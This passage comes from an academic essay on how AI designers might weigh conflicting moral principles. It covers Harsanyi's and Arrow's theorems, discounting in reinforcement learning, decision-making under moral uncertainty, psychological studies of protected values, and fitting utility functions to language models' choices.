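Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that the critics assume a precise notion of well-being that may never have existed. On this view, utilitarians before decision theory had no settled account of what makes one gain in well-being twice as large as another. The word "well-being" could refer to any of several measures, so Harsanyi was entitled to choose one, and the dispute is about what the word means. Greaves accepts, however, that the theorem supports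 only *weighted* utilitarianism, on which some people's well-being may count for more than others'.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, try instead to supply the missing link between welfare and vNM utility. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, and assume that this person can extend the ranking to lotteries while obeying the vNM axioms and being indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone affected is. They prove that, given enough variety in people's circumstances, each person's welfare must be a vNM utility.

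A utilitarian considers it equally good for two people to have 100 units of welfare and none, none and 100, or 50 each. By Harsanyi's theorem, a weighted sum of the two people's vNM utilities must also give these three outcomes the same value. If each person's utility is the square root of their welfare, no positive weights can do that. With equal weights, for example, the sums are 10, 10 and about 14.1. The three sums can be equal only if the relation between welfare and utility is a straight line. So anyone who accepts the vNM axioms and the Pareto condition must maximise a weighted sum of welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin admit that the weights may still be unequal, and that critics can reject the vNM axioms or the Pareto condition.

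Greaves's reply may also work for honesty. Nobody has a settled way to tell whether one message is twice as honest as another, so a designer might as well use judgments about risk to define such comparisons. Fleurbaey and Mongin's repair is harder to transfer because it starts with someone who can already add one person's welfare to another's. The medical program's designers would have to start with a known exchange rate between honesty and distress, which they don't have.

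### When designers know only the order

Designers often know less than this section has assumed. They may know which options each principle ranks higher, but not by how much. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that this is too little information for a general method. With three or more options, no rule can take any set of rankings whatever and do all of the following:

- produce a complete and transitive overall ranking
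- satisfy the Pareto condition
- avoid letting one ranking always decide the result
- compare two options using only how the separate rankings order those two

Majority voting among kindness, speed and memorability fails the first of these because it ranked a visit, a phone call and a letter in a circle.

The last requirement is the natural one to give up. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example in which four of five kindergarten children prefer option x to option y. Those four get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 each under y. The fifth child has a fatal illness, and only y includes the cure. A rule based only on how each child ranks x and y can't account for the fifth child having far more at stake. Giving every child a vNM utility function doesn't by itself avoid the impossibility, because we still need some way to compare one child's gains with another's.

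Harsanyi's theorem doesn't contradict Arrow's, because it concerns one fixed set of rankings and an overall ranking that someone has already formed. Arrow was looking for a rule that would work for any rankings. A designer who wants an AI system to learn people's principles and then combine them needs that kind of rule.

Principles can also differ in the kind of measurement they allow. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, suggest that we might measure pleasure on a scale with a true zero, the satisfaction of preferences on a scale like Celsius, and the contemplation of beauty only by order. They discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya, which implies that under conditions similar to Arrow's, one group of dimensions with the same kind of scale must determine the overall ranking, and the others can't even break ties.

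Economists usually avoid Arrow's result by comparing welfare between people. Hedden and Nebel doubt that this will work for values, because it seems "nonsensical" to compare how courageous someone is with how honest they are. They prefer to reject the requirement that rescaling one dimension never change the overall ranking. In the table above, multiplying the distress utilities by 10 changed the winner, which violates that requirement. Rejecting it allows weighted sums again, along with many other methods. Hedden and Nebel don't choose among these methods, and they suspect that no single one suits every concept.

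### Principles that look different distances ahead

Weighing principles is harder for a program that makes a long series of decisions, because their effects can last for different lengths of time. Distress may matter mostly today, while the trust that comes from honesty lasts for years. In reinforcement learning, designers represent such differences with a discount factor, a number below 1 that they multiply a reward by for each step of delay. They usually also assume that rewards are Markovian, meaning that the reward at each step depends only on the current situation and action.

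In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved a result much like Harsanyi's theorem. If all objectives have the same discount factor, a single Markovian reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several objectives only if the ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of those objectives. Apart from trivial cases, it can't reproduce rules that give one objective strict priority, improve whichever objective does worst, or meet a minimum on one objective before pursuing another.

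Pitis showed that when discount factors differ, even a weighted sum fails. In his example, an agent can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It puts off work forever, which is the worst plan in the table. Pitis proved that this problem is general. If the objectives can have different discount factors, no Markovian combination can satisfy the vNM axioms, keep the agent indifferent between options that are equally good on every objective, and ensure that the agent still agrees tomorrow with the plan it made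 today.

Pitis solves this by letting the weights depend on the past. After each day, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor, so after one day the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing again before starting work is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while starting work immediately is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan. However, the agent must then follow the first day's values on every later day. If the objectives belong to successive generations, the first generation decides for all the others, so Pitis also proposes letting old weights gradually fade.

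*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies the same difficulty when one AI agent acts for several people. In its example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. Expanding it would cost each of them $1 million once and raise their earnings to $6 million each a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3, so Alice wants to expand immediately and Bob never wants to. Waiting exactly two years gives the highest sum of their discounted payoffs, so the agent has to keep track of time. Bahmani and colleagues prove that an agent can always achieve the highest sum with a limited memory of this kind, and that under mild conditions a computer can find the right strategy efficiently.

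The calculation maximizes the simple sum of the two owners' payoffs. A designer who thought Bob should count double could double his rewards before running it, and the best time to expand would then be after three years.

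## What if we do not know which moral theory is right?

The weights that the axioms leave open might come from probabilities. Suppose honesty and patient distress are the central concerns of two rival moral theories, rather than two considerations that both count. Only one theory is correct, and the designers of the medical program don't know which. This is moral uncertainty, and more facts wouldn't remove it. The designers could know exactly how each patient would react to bad news and still not know whether honesty or distress matters.

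The standard proposal, which William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is a score for how strong the reasons to choose it are if that theory is true. For each option, we multiply its score under each theory by the probability that the theory is true, then add up the results. We choose the option with the highest total.

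The philosopher Stefan Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, gives the example of Raphael, who has one painkiller. He can give it to Martha, who has a mild headache, or to Baldwin, a donkey in much greater pain. Raphael is unsure whether animals matter morally. With some made-up numbers, his choice looks like this:

| Option | Human-centred theory (probability 0.7) | Impartial theory (probability 0.3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
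|---|---|---|---|
| Treat Martha | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Treat Baldwin | 0 | 10 | 3 |

Raphael thinks the human-centred theory is more likely to be true, but he should still treat Baldwin because more is at stake under the impartial theory.

The table assumes that both theories give Martha's relief the same value. If the human-centred theory instead makes human pain ten times as important as the impartial theory does, treating Martha scores 10 in the first column, for a total of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3, and Raphael should treat her. This changes the intertheoretic comparison, which is how much is at stake according to one theory relative to another, but leaves each theory's own ranking the same.

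Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, note that such comparisons are easier to justify between similar theories, such as two egalitarian theories that differ only in how bad they take inequality to be. They also compare the formula with the weighted sum in Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, where the weights are just coefficients rather than probabilities. But when each theory's scores come from its own vNM ranking, its weight depends on both its probability and the size of its unit, which remains arbitrary until someone makes an intertheoretic comparison.

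### Riedener's theorem

Riedener has made the most direct attempt to derive this formula from the vNM axioms. His theorem covers uncertainty about axiologies, which are theories of what is morally better, but not about theories of duty. By "better", he means better in light of the person's uncertainty. If the human-centred theory is true, treating Martha is better in one sense, but a different option may be better in light of Raphael's uncertainty. Similarly, he shouldn't give Martha a pill that might be poison, even if it turns out to be a painkiller.

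The simplest version comes from Riedener (2015), in *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty*. It assumes a finite number of outcomes and theories, and treats an option as a lottery over pairs of a theory and an outcome, such as "the honesty theory is true and the patient gets full disclosure". There are three conditions:

1. Each theory's ranking of ordinary lotteries obeys the vNM axioms.
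2. The overall ranking, which takes the uncertainty into account, obeys them too.
3. Between options that give the theories the same probabilities, the overall ranking satisfies the Pareto condition, with the theories that have some probability in place of people.

So one option is at least as good as another overall if and only if its expected value across the theories is at least as high.

The proof applies the vNM theorem to the pairs, treating each pair as an outcome. Edi Karni and David Schmeidler had proved this result in 1980 for cases where an outcome's value depends on the state of the world, as the pleasure of a hike depends on the weather. In Riedener's version, the state of the world is which moral theory is true. The overall ranking gives every pair a utility. The Pareto condition then ensures that the utilities of the pairs containing the honesty theory fit that theory's own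 ranking, and likewise for the distress theory.

*An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* (Riedener, 2020) derives the theories' probabilities instead of assuming them. It adds a second overall ranking, of options that specify what happens if each theory is true but not how likely each theory is. Both overall rankings must obey the vNM axioms. Roughly, they must also agree about which of two options is better when the options differ only in what happens under one theory. Each theory must rank at least one option above another, and so must the second overall ranking. Together, these conditions determine unique probabilities for the theories and one set of utilities for all of them. We can still apply a positive affine transformation, but it has to be the same for every theory, so we can no longer multiply the distress utilities by ten without doing the same to the honesty utilities.

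### Where the comparisons come from

That last result matters most because it seems to supply the exchange rate that Harsanyi's theorem lacked. An example shows where the rate comes from.

Suppose the ethics committee judges that full disclosure and silence would be equally good overall if the honesty theory had a probability of 0.2 and the distress theory 0.8. Then 0.2 times the utility gap between the two options under the honesty theory must equal 0.8 times the gap under the distress theory, so the honesty theory's gap is four times as large. We can keep the distress utilities at 0 for full disclosure, 0.6 for partial disclosure and 1 for silence, and multiply the honesty utilities by four, which gives 4, 2.4 and 0.

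That single judgement determines what the program should do at every other probability. Silence is best if the honesty theory's probability is below about 14%, partial disclosure between about 14% and 27%, and full disclosure above that. A committee with a firm view about one case can use the theorem to work out what to do in many others, or to discover that its views about several cases are inconsistent.

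But the committee had to make the first judgement without help from the theorem. It can't explain why the tie comes at 0.2 by saying that four times as much is at stake according to the honesty theory. On Riedener's account, having four times as much at stake just consists in facts about the overall ranking, such as this tie, so it can't be a reason for that ranking.

Riedener acknowledges that he is proposing a definition of such comparisons rather than discovering what they meant all along, because he thinks that precise claims of this kind have no clear meaning in ordinary language. If someone tells us that saving one person is 3.7 times as good as saving another, we don't know what they mean by 3.7 until they explain it.

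Riedener also accepts that Completeness assumes the theories are fully comparable, which many philosophers deny. He quotes Edward Gracely, who called comparisons between theories "essentially meaningless", and John Broome, who thinks that for most theories "we cannot take a sensible average". Someone who agrees with them should rank one option above another only when no theory they give any probability disagrees. The honesty and distress theories disagree about how to rank any two of full disclosure, partial disclosure and silence, so this person could not rank any of the three against another, which violates Completeness. The theorem therefore assumes that the comparisons exist, although it gives a precise account of what they would be.

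Completeness also requires the committee to rank some very strange options, such as pressing a button that produces full disclosure if the distress theory is true and silence if the honesty theory is true. Riedener replies that a demon could build such a button, so asking how good it would be to press it isn't absurd. Even if that is right, few people will have reliable intuitions about the answer.

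Riedener himself doubts that every pair of theories is fully comparable. For example, only beauty might have value on one theory and only well-being on another. So he uses a result by the decision theorist Robert Nau to extend the theorem to allow gaps in the overall ranking. This makes the theorem more plausible, but it means that some choices between theories have no answer.

### Theories that break the axioms

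The first condition excludes many theories that people hold, including those that treat some options as incomparable, give some values strict priority over others, or allow Buchak's kind of caution. It also excludes ordinary utilitarianism if an infinite future can have infinite value, because infinite value violates Continuity.

A designer might still give a 5% probability to a theory that the theorem excludes for breaking an axiom. If the designer were certain of that theory, the overall ranking would presumably follow it and break the axiom too. The overall ranking has to cover that case, so we can't assume it always obeys the axioms. Riedener concludes from this that people who are reasonably unsure whether the vNM axioms are correct, and who let this doubt affect their preferences, need not have preferences that satisfy the axioms. So a designer can't defend the axioms by saying that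 they are probably right.

Theories that favour caution also make "expected value" ambiguous. Suppose one rescue plan has an even chance of saving 100 people or nobody, and another is certain to save 45. Two theories are equally likely, and both value a certain result at the number of people saved. The first values the risky plan at 50, while the second is cautious and values it at 30. If we average the two theories' values for each whole plan, the risky plan gets 40 and the certain one gets 45. If we instead average the theories' values for each possible result, and then average across the results, the risky plan gets 50 and ranks higher. Dietrich and Jabarian call the first method standard and show that maximising expected value does not require it. The two methods agree when every theory values a lottery at the average value of its outcomes.

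Some moral theories only rank options. MacAskill and his co-authors suggest scoring these theories' options with a voting rule: an option's score is the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it. The score therefore depends on which other options are available. They chose this rule because it seems reasonable, not because the vNM axioms imply it.

### Small probabilities and enormous stakes

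Expected choiceworthiness can let an improbable theory determine every decision, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Suppose the designers are 99% sure that partial disclosure is better than full disclosure by 10 units. They give the remaining 1% to a strict theory on which withholding anything from a patient is a terrible wrong, which makes partial disclosure worse than full disclosure by a million units. The 99% contributes 9.9 units in favour of partial disclosure, and the 1% contributes 10,000 against it. The strict theory would determine the choice unless the designers gave it a probability below about one in 100,000.

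One reply is that we already reason this way about facts. A doctor who is 99% sure that a drug is safe may still be right not to prescribe it for a headache. But we have evidence about how bad it is to die from a drug, and no comparable evidence that the strict theory's unit is the same size as the other theories' units.

Riedener's definition of intertheoretic comparisons suggests a better reply. On that definition, how much is at stake under a theory depends on the designers' judgments about which options are better overall. If they judge that partial disclosure would still be better overall with a 1% chance that the strict theory is true, then the strict theory's gap must be less than 990 units. This prevents the strict theory from dominating, but only because the designers decided beforehand that its domination was unacceptable. The reply also fails for an absolutist theory that puts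 infinitely much at stake, since such a theory violates Continuity.

### Other ways of deciding

Some philosophers would follow the most probable theory. This rule, known as My Favourite Theory, needs no intertheoretic comparisons, and an improbable theory can't dominate the decision. But it ignores every other theory, even when the favourite theory is indifferent between the options. Suppose the program can deliver the truth kindly or bluntly, and honesty is the favourite theory. The rule ranks the two messages equally, although the kind one is better according to the distress theory and no worse according to the honesty theory. This violates the Pareto condition.

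An obvious repair, letting the less probable theory break ties, violates continuity. If we add a third message, a lie exactly as distressing as the blunt truth, the repaired rule ranks the kind truth first, the blunt truth second and the lie last. Continuity requires some mixture of the kind truth and the lie to be exactly as good as the blunt truth. No mixture is, because any chance of the lie makes it worse than the blunt truth by the favourite theory.

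The rule also depends on how we count theories. If the honesty theory has a probability of 0.4 and the distress theory 0.6, the distress theory is the favourite. If we then count two versions of the distress theory separately, each with a probability of 0.3, the honesty theory becomes the favourite, even though the two versions together still have a probability of 0.6.

A more cautious approach is to prefer options that do reasonably well by every theory. Riedener considers a rule that averages the square roots of the theories' scores instead of the scores themselves. Suppose two theories are equally likely. One option scores 0 on the first theory and 31 on the second, and another scores 30 and 0. The rule gives them about 2.8 and 2.7. A coin toss between them has expected scores of 15 and 15.5, which gives about 3.9, so the rule ranks the toss above both options. That violates Independence,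 just as tossing a coin for the kidney seemed to. The case for the toss is weaker here, though, because moral theories aren't people who could complain, as Bob can, that they never had a chance.

Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have explored a bargaining method in which different parts of the agent, each committed to a different theory, negotiate over what to do. In one well-known solution, from John Nash, the parties choose the option with the largest product of gains over what they would get without an agreement. Parties with more probable theories can have more bargaining power. Suppose the honesty and distress theories are equally probable, and the two sides will toss a coin between full disclosure and silence if they can't agree. The toss is worth 0.5 to each side and partial disclosure is worth 0.6, so both gain 0.1 by settling on partial disclosure. Multiplying every distress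 utility by ten multiplies that side's gain by ten for every option, so the agreement stays the same.

Bargaining therefore avoids the problem of common units and is somewhat less prone to fanaticism. But its results depend on what would happen without an agreement, and it is unclear what having no agreement means when the parties are all within one agent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that maximising expected choiceworthiness is still the better approach.

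Nick Bostrom proposed a looser version in which delegates represent each theory in an imaginary parliament, with seats in proportion to the theory's probability. Delegates can trade votes, so those with few seats might get their way on the issues most important under their theory. This is an attractive picture of compromise, but a designer would still have to specify how the delegates negotiate.

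All these methods assume that people can believe a moral theory to some degree. But some philosophers think that moral judgements are more like desires than beliefs. Nicholas Makins has argued that, on this view, ambivalence can play the role of moral doubt, with a person holding conflicting attitudes towards the same thing. The strength of an attitude isn't a probability, so anyone who used it in the formula would again have to choose weights.

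### Does moral uncertainty matter at all?

Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden have questioned whether moral uncertainty should affect what people do. In Weatherson's view, good people care directly about things like honesty and the welfare of others. Someone who gives up steak only because eating meat might be wrong seems to care about an abstraction instead of animals.

Riedener replies that his theory is a standard for judging options and needn't describe how anyone thinks when choosing. He adds that when people are torn between values, there may be no single thing they care about that could guide them. This seems right for the medical program's designers. They have to decide how the program will behave, and telling them to care about patients doesn't settle whether it should favour honesty or comfort.

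Harman's argument is about blame. She imagines a member of a Mafia family who is certain that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people. If moral beliefs determined what he ought to do in the relevant sense, he wouldn't be blameworthy for the killings, but Harman thinks he is. Riedener doubts that we know enough about the man to blame him, since people can acquire terrible beliefs through no fault of their own. He also replies, more convincingly, that his theory is not about blame. Someone deciding what to do about climate change should be trying to do good rather than avoid criticism.

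Designers who are unsure which moral theory is true may also be unsure whether to maximise expected choiceworthiness, follow the theory they find most plausible or have the theories bargain. They may then be unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on, in a regress that is hard to stop. Riedener admits that he has no complete answer. He compares moral reflection to gathering evidence. The statistician I. J. Good proved that gathering evidence can be expected to improve decisions when it takes no time, money or effort. But Good's proof assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected value, which is one of the approaches the designers are unsure about.

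### Two attempts to build it

In 2023, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki built a working version of the proposal, described in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*. They trained three copies of the language model DeBERTa on moral examples written by crowdworkers, one copy each for utilitarianism, deontology (the ethics of duty) and virtue ethics. The utilitarian model gives each action a score. The deontological model estimates the probability that the action is permissible. The virtue model picks the most fitting of 695 words for character traits and scores the action by how positive that word is. The system then divides each model's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are, and adds the three results for each action. The theories have equal weight because a survey of philosophers had found roughly equal support for them.

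The combined system was right 82.3% of the time on a test of everyday moral judgements, compared with 76.5% for the utilitarian model, 71.5% for the deontological model and 77.1% for the virtue model. Three doctoral students in philosophy judged its answers on 16 pairs of actions. They agreed with 14 of its answers and with 13 from Delphi, a model that other researchers had trained directly on everyday moral judgements. None of the students thought either system would help an expert in ethics, and only one thought the combined system would help a non-expert more than Delphi would. Their main complaint was that neither system gave reasons.

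The higher accuracy is a real improvement in predicting common opinion, but we can learn little from it about moral uncertainty, because combining several imperfect predictors often improves accuracy, whatever they predict. The scores are also questionable measures of choiceworthiness, since being 90% sure that an action is permissible is different from thinking it very good. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that the utilitarian examples considered only the well-being of the person described, not of everyone affected.

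When the system compares just two actions, dividing by the standard deviation also makes the difference between them the same size for every theory, however large or small it was on that theory's original scale. With equal weights, the method becomes a majority vote among the three theories, and how much is at stake no longer affects the result.

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) propose adjusting the theories' probabilities to the situation. Their example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient in the right room or a supply of insulin in the left room, which may save many diabetics if the blockade continues. FROBO has little time or computing power to predict whether the blockade will continue, so its utilitarian estimate of the insulin's value is unreliable. Szabo and Modgil therefore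 reduce the probability of utilitarianism from 0.6 to 0.2 when FROBO evaluates the left room, and leave it at 0.6 for the right room.

In their first calculation, the right room wins by 1.2 to 0.2, and it would have won by 1.2 to 0.6 without the adjustment. Their second calculation has a stranger result. It uses two versions of utilitarianism, and both rank the left room higher.

| | Left room | Right room |
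|---|---|---|
| Score by the first theory | 1 | 0 |
| Score by the second theory | 4 | 3 |
| Adjusted probability of the first theory | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted probability of the second theory | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 2.2 | 2.61 |

FROBO goes to the right room, although both theories favour the left. This violates the Pareto condition, and Szabo and Modgil prove that the problem is general for their way of adjusting probabilities. They don't consider it a flaw and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups hides or reverses a pattern found within them. For example, the University of California, Berkeley, once admitted a larger share of male applicants than of female applicants. Within departments, however, most of the gap disappeared, and some departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. The overall gap arose largely because women more often applied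 to departments that were hard to get into.

The comparison isn't convincing. Men and women applied to different departments, but FROBO faces one choice, and a moral theory can't be more likely to be true of one room than of the other. The unreliable part is the robot's prediction about the blockade. This uncertainty is about the facts, so it belongs in the left room's score under each theory.

The calculation also depends on where each theory's zero is. If we subtract 3 from both of the second theory's scores, the difference between them stays the same, but the left room now gets 1 and the right room 0, so FROBO goes left. If the theories' probabilities are the same for every option, as Riedener's Pareto condition assumes, moving a theory's zero doesn't change which option scores highest.

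Szabo and Modgil base each theory's starting probability on the share of people who support it, much as Takeshita and colleagues relied on a survey of philosophers. Popularity is easy to measure, and using it may be a fair way to divide influence among people who disagree. But if 60% of people are utilitarians, it doesn't follow that utilitarianism has a 60% chance of being true.

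## Do people and AI models choose as if they had one moral utility function?

The designers of the medical program could try to measure the weights that people already use instead of choosing the weights themselves. If a nurse's moral choices all fit one utility function, that function contains an exchange rate between honesty and distress, which the designers could copy. They could also look for an exchange rate in an existing AI model's choices, but those choices would also have to fit one function.

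An experiment that offers choices among outcomes without risk can reveal a circular ranking, which violates Transitivity. It tests Completeness only if people can answer that neither option is better. Independence and Continuity are conditions on lotteries, so only choices that involve risk can test them.

### Values that people say they won't trade

Some people reject the idea of an exchange rate between certain values. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked 127 students from political groups ranging from libertarian to Marxist to judge routine purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and legally forbidden ones, such as votes, organs and adoption rights. On a scale from 1 to 7, average outrage was 2.68 for the routine purchases and 4.48 for the forbidden ones, though the libertarians hardly minded either kind.

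In a second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director called Robert. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy called Johnny or on equipment and doctors' salaries. The table shows how outraged they were, on average, at his decision.

| Robert's decision | Made quickly | Made after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Save Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Keep the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |

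In another version, Robert had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver. People were less outraged when he thought for a long time before deciding (an average outrage of 3.18) than when he decided quickly (4.37).

None of this violates an axiom. On average, participants clearly thought it better to save Johnny than to keep the money. Their anger at Robert's hesitation is also compatible with a utility function, because an outcome can include what the agent did and why. "Robert saves Johnny at once" could have a higher utility than "Robert saves Johnny after weighing him against the money". The anger is mainly a problem for measurement, since people who find a trade-off shameful may not tell a researcher how they would make it. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept such trade-offs once someone presents them as routine, or as a choice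 between two sacred values. For example, someone could say the $1 million would buy equipment that would save other children.

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) studied values that people say they would never trade for anything else. In five experiments, people who resisted trade-offs tended to get angry about them, deny that they were necessary, and pay little attention to the amount of harm. For instance, they might consider it as bad to destroy a small forest as a large one.

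Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested whether people hold to these values when challenged. They interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest. In 57% of cases, the students said no benefit could justify the action. When the interviewer asked them to imagine a benefit that could, they thought of one about half the time, but they changed only 10% of their original answers.

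Another of their experiments involved risk, so it bears on Continuity. They asked 49 people whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat, given various benefits (such as halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries) and various harms (such as fatal allergic reactions, or the extinction of a wild plant). A person counted as having a protected value if they said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or unacceptable even then. The table shows how often people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

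| Risk of harm | Without a protected value | With a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

In 43% of cases, people who had ruled out any harm accepted a one-in-10-million risk of it. The refusals in the other cases don't show that people violate Continuity, because those who refused might have accepted a risk of one in a billion. No experiment could rule this out, since there is always a smaller probability to try.

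The approvals don't confirm Continuity either. Baron and Leshner suggest that people may treat very small probabilities as zero, which is how Lee-Stronach proposes to defend lexical priority. People also had to correct any answer on the questionnaire that rated a worse gamble above a better one, so even careless answers would have tended to show approval falling as the risk rose.

People who refuse to trade off certain values may choose more consistently than other people when the same options are framed differently. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* found that people with strong protected values gave the same answers under different framings, while people with few such values changed theirs.

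Berman and Kupor (2020) found that people often refuse to cause harm in exchange for some benefit when they could avoid causing any harm. But if they have to cause some harm anyway, they become much more willing to cause extra harm for extra benefit. A utility function can represent this pattern if it gives the first bit of harm a large penalty of its own, but not if it only gives each unit of harm a fixed weight. If the medical program's designers used a fixed weight, and measured the exchange rate between harm and benefit in one kind of case, they would get it wrong in the other.

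### Trading civilians for soldiers

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, tested whether people weigh two moral values consistently. They asked 1,745 American adults how a country certain to win a war should end it. The country can bomb civilians, which makes the enemy surrender sooner and saves soldiers on both sides, or fight conventionally, which spares the civilians. Most scenarios also allowed a compromise between the two. Each person judged 21 scenarios with different numbers of lives at stake, then judged them again with a different background story.

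To see what an inconsistency looks like, suppose that sacrificing 2 million civilians would save 7 million soldiers, and someone spares all the civilians. In another scenario, sacrificing 3 million civilians would save 6 million soldiers, and the same person sacrifices them all. They could instead have spared 2 million of those civilians and still saved 2 million soldiers. If saving more soldiers is better when the number of civilians spared is the same, their ranking is circular:

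2 million civilians ≽ 7 million soldiers ≻ 6 million soldiers ≽ 2 million civilians and 2 million soldiers ≻ 2 million civilians.

Economists call the condition that excludes such patterns the generalized axiom of revealed preference. A person could violate it up to 152 times in the 21 scenarios, and someone answering at random would typically violate it 61 times. Depending on the background story, 71% to 78% of participants never violated it. About a fifth of participants gave the same extreme answer every time, which makes consistency easy. But 71% chose a compromise at least once, and most of them also never violated the axiom.

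These results count against psychologist Joshua Greene's theory that people reject harming bystanders because of an emotional alarm, which they can't weigh against anything else. Greene responded that the theory does allow compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered in *Reply to Greene* that the theory still can't explain why the compromises were so consistent.

But the weights changed with the background story. When neither group had wanted the war, the average answers fitted a function that gave civilians a weight of 0.61 and soldiers 0.39. The civilians' weight rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind constructs a temporary function for each situation. One function could still cover all three stories if the description of each outcome included who had supported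 the war, but designers would then have to discover every other fact that affects the weights.

All the outcomes were certain, so the experiment doesn't test Independence or Continuity. It doesn't really test Completeness either, because participants couldn't say that two options were incomparable. The fitted function is only ordinal because participants didn't choose between lotteries, so it isn't yet a vNM utility function.

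### Adding or bargaining

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) compared two rules for combining the interests of several groups. One adds the groups' gains, and the other multiplies them, as in Nash's bargaining solution. In one scenario, three equally large groups would save the following amounts on a medical visit.

| Proposal | Group A | Group B | Group C | Sum | Product |
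|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the highest sum and the third has the highest product. When the rules disagreed and people saw only the numbers, 116 of 216 answers matched the product and 37 matched the sum. People who also saw a bar chart favoured the product by 165 to 26, even though the proposal with the highest sum covered the largest area in the chart. The phrase "best compromise" in the question may have encouraged people to prefer equal shares.

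This is evidence against adding up dollars, but not against combining values in a weighted sum. When outcomes are certain, multiplying the gains ranks them in the same order as adding the logarithms of the gains. So people who favour the product could be adding utilities in which each extra dollar counts for less when a group has already gained a lot.

Lotteries could distinguish these explanations. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two groups gains $101 and which gains $1. Each group can expect $51 on average, so if we multiply the expected gains, the toss is as good as $51 for each group. If we instead add the logarithms of the gains in each outcome, the toss is as good as about $10 for each. Only the first method violates Independence, because it ranks the toss above both of its outcomes, which are equally good. Moore and colleagues used only outcomes without risk, so their results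 fit both explanations.

The rules may also rarely disagree in practice. Moore and colleagues applied them to Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that lists values for and against actions such as lying to protect a friend. This is closer to the medical program's task because it combines principles rather than groups of people. The rules gave different verdicts in 1,521 of 98,694 cases (about 1.5%).

The language model GPT-4's choices favoured the product even more strongly than people's did. But in one of the two sets of scenarios, when both rules recommended the same proposal, GPT-4 chose it no more often than chance in three of the four conditions. So it was probably using another method that often happened to agree with the product.

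### Fitting a function to a language model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied 23 language models using a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They then assigned each outcome a utility that varies randomly around an average. The larger the gap between two averages, the more reliably the model should choose the outcome with the higher average.

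This method described larger models better than smaller ones. In the largest, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of randomly selected groups of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. Tests on newer models gave similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models scored between 0.957 and 1 for transitivity, where 1 means no cycles.

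The evidence for Completeness is much weaker. Mazeika and colleagues treat the larger models' decisiveness as a sign of Completeness, but the models had no way to report that two outcomes were incomparable. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends". When asked directly about their preferences, the models gave one of these answers 48.2% to 100% of the time. "Depends" may just mean that the question left out something important, so this doesn't prove that the models treat options as incomparable, but it suggests that forced choices can produce a ranking where a model would otherwise have given none.

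The order and wording of a question can also affect the answer. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of options in both orders and pooled the results, so a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between all the options. They also tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages and with different phrasings, typing errors and option labels, and the utilities stayed much the same.

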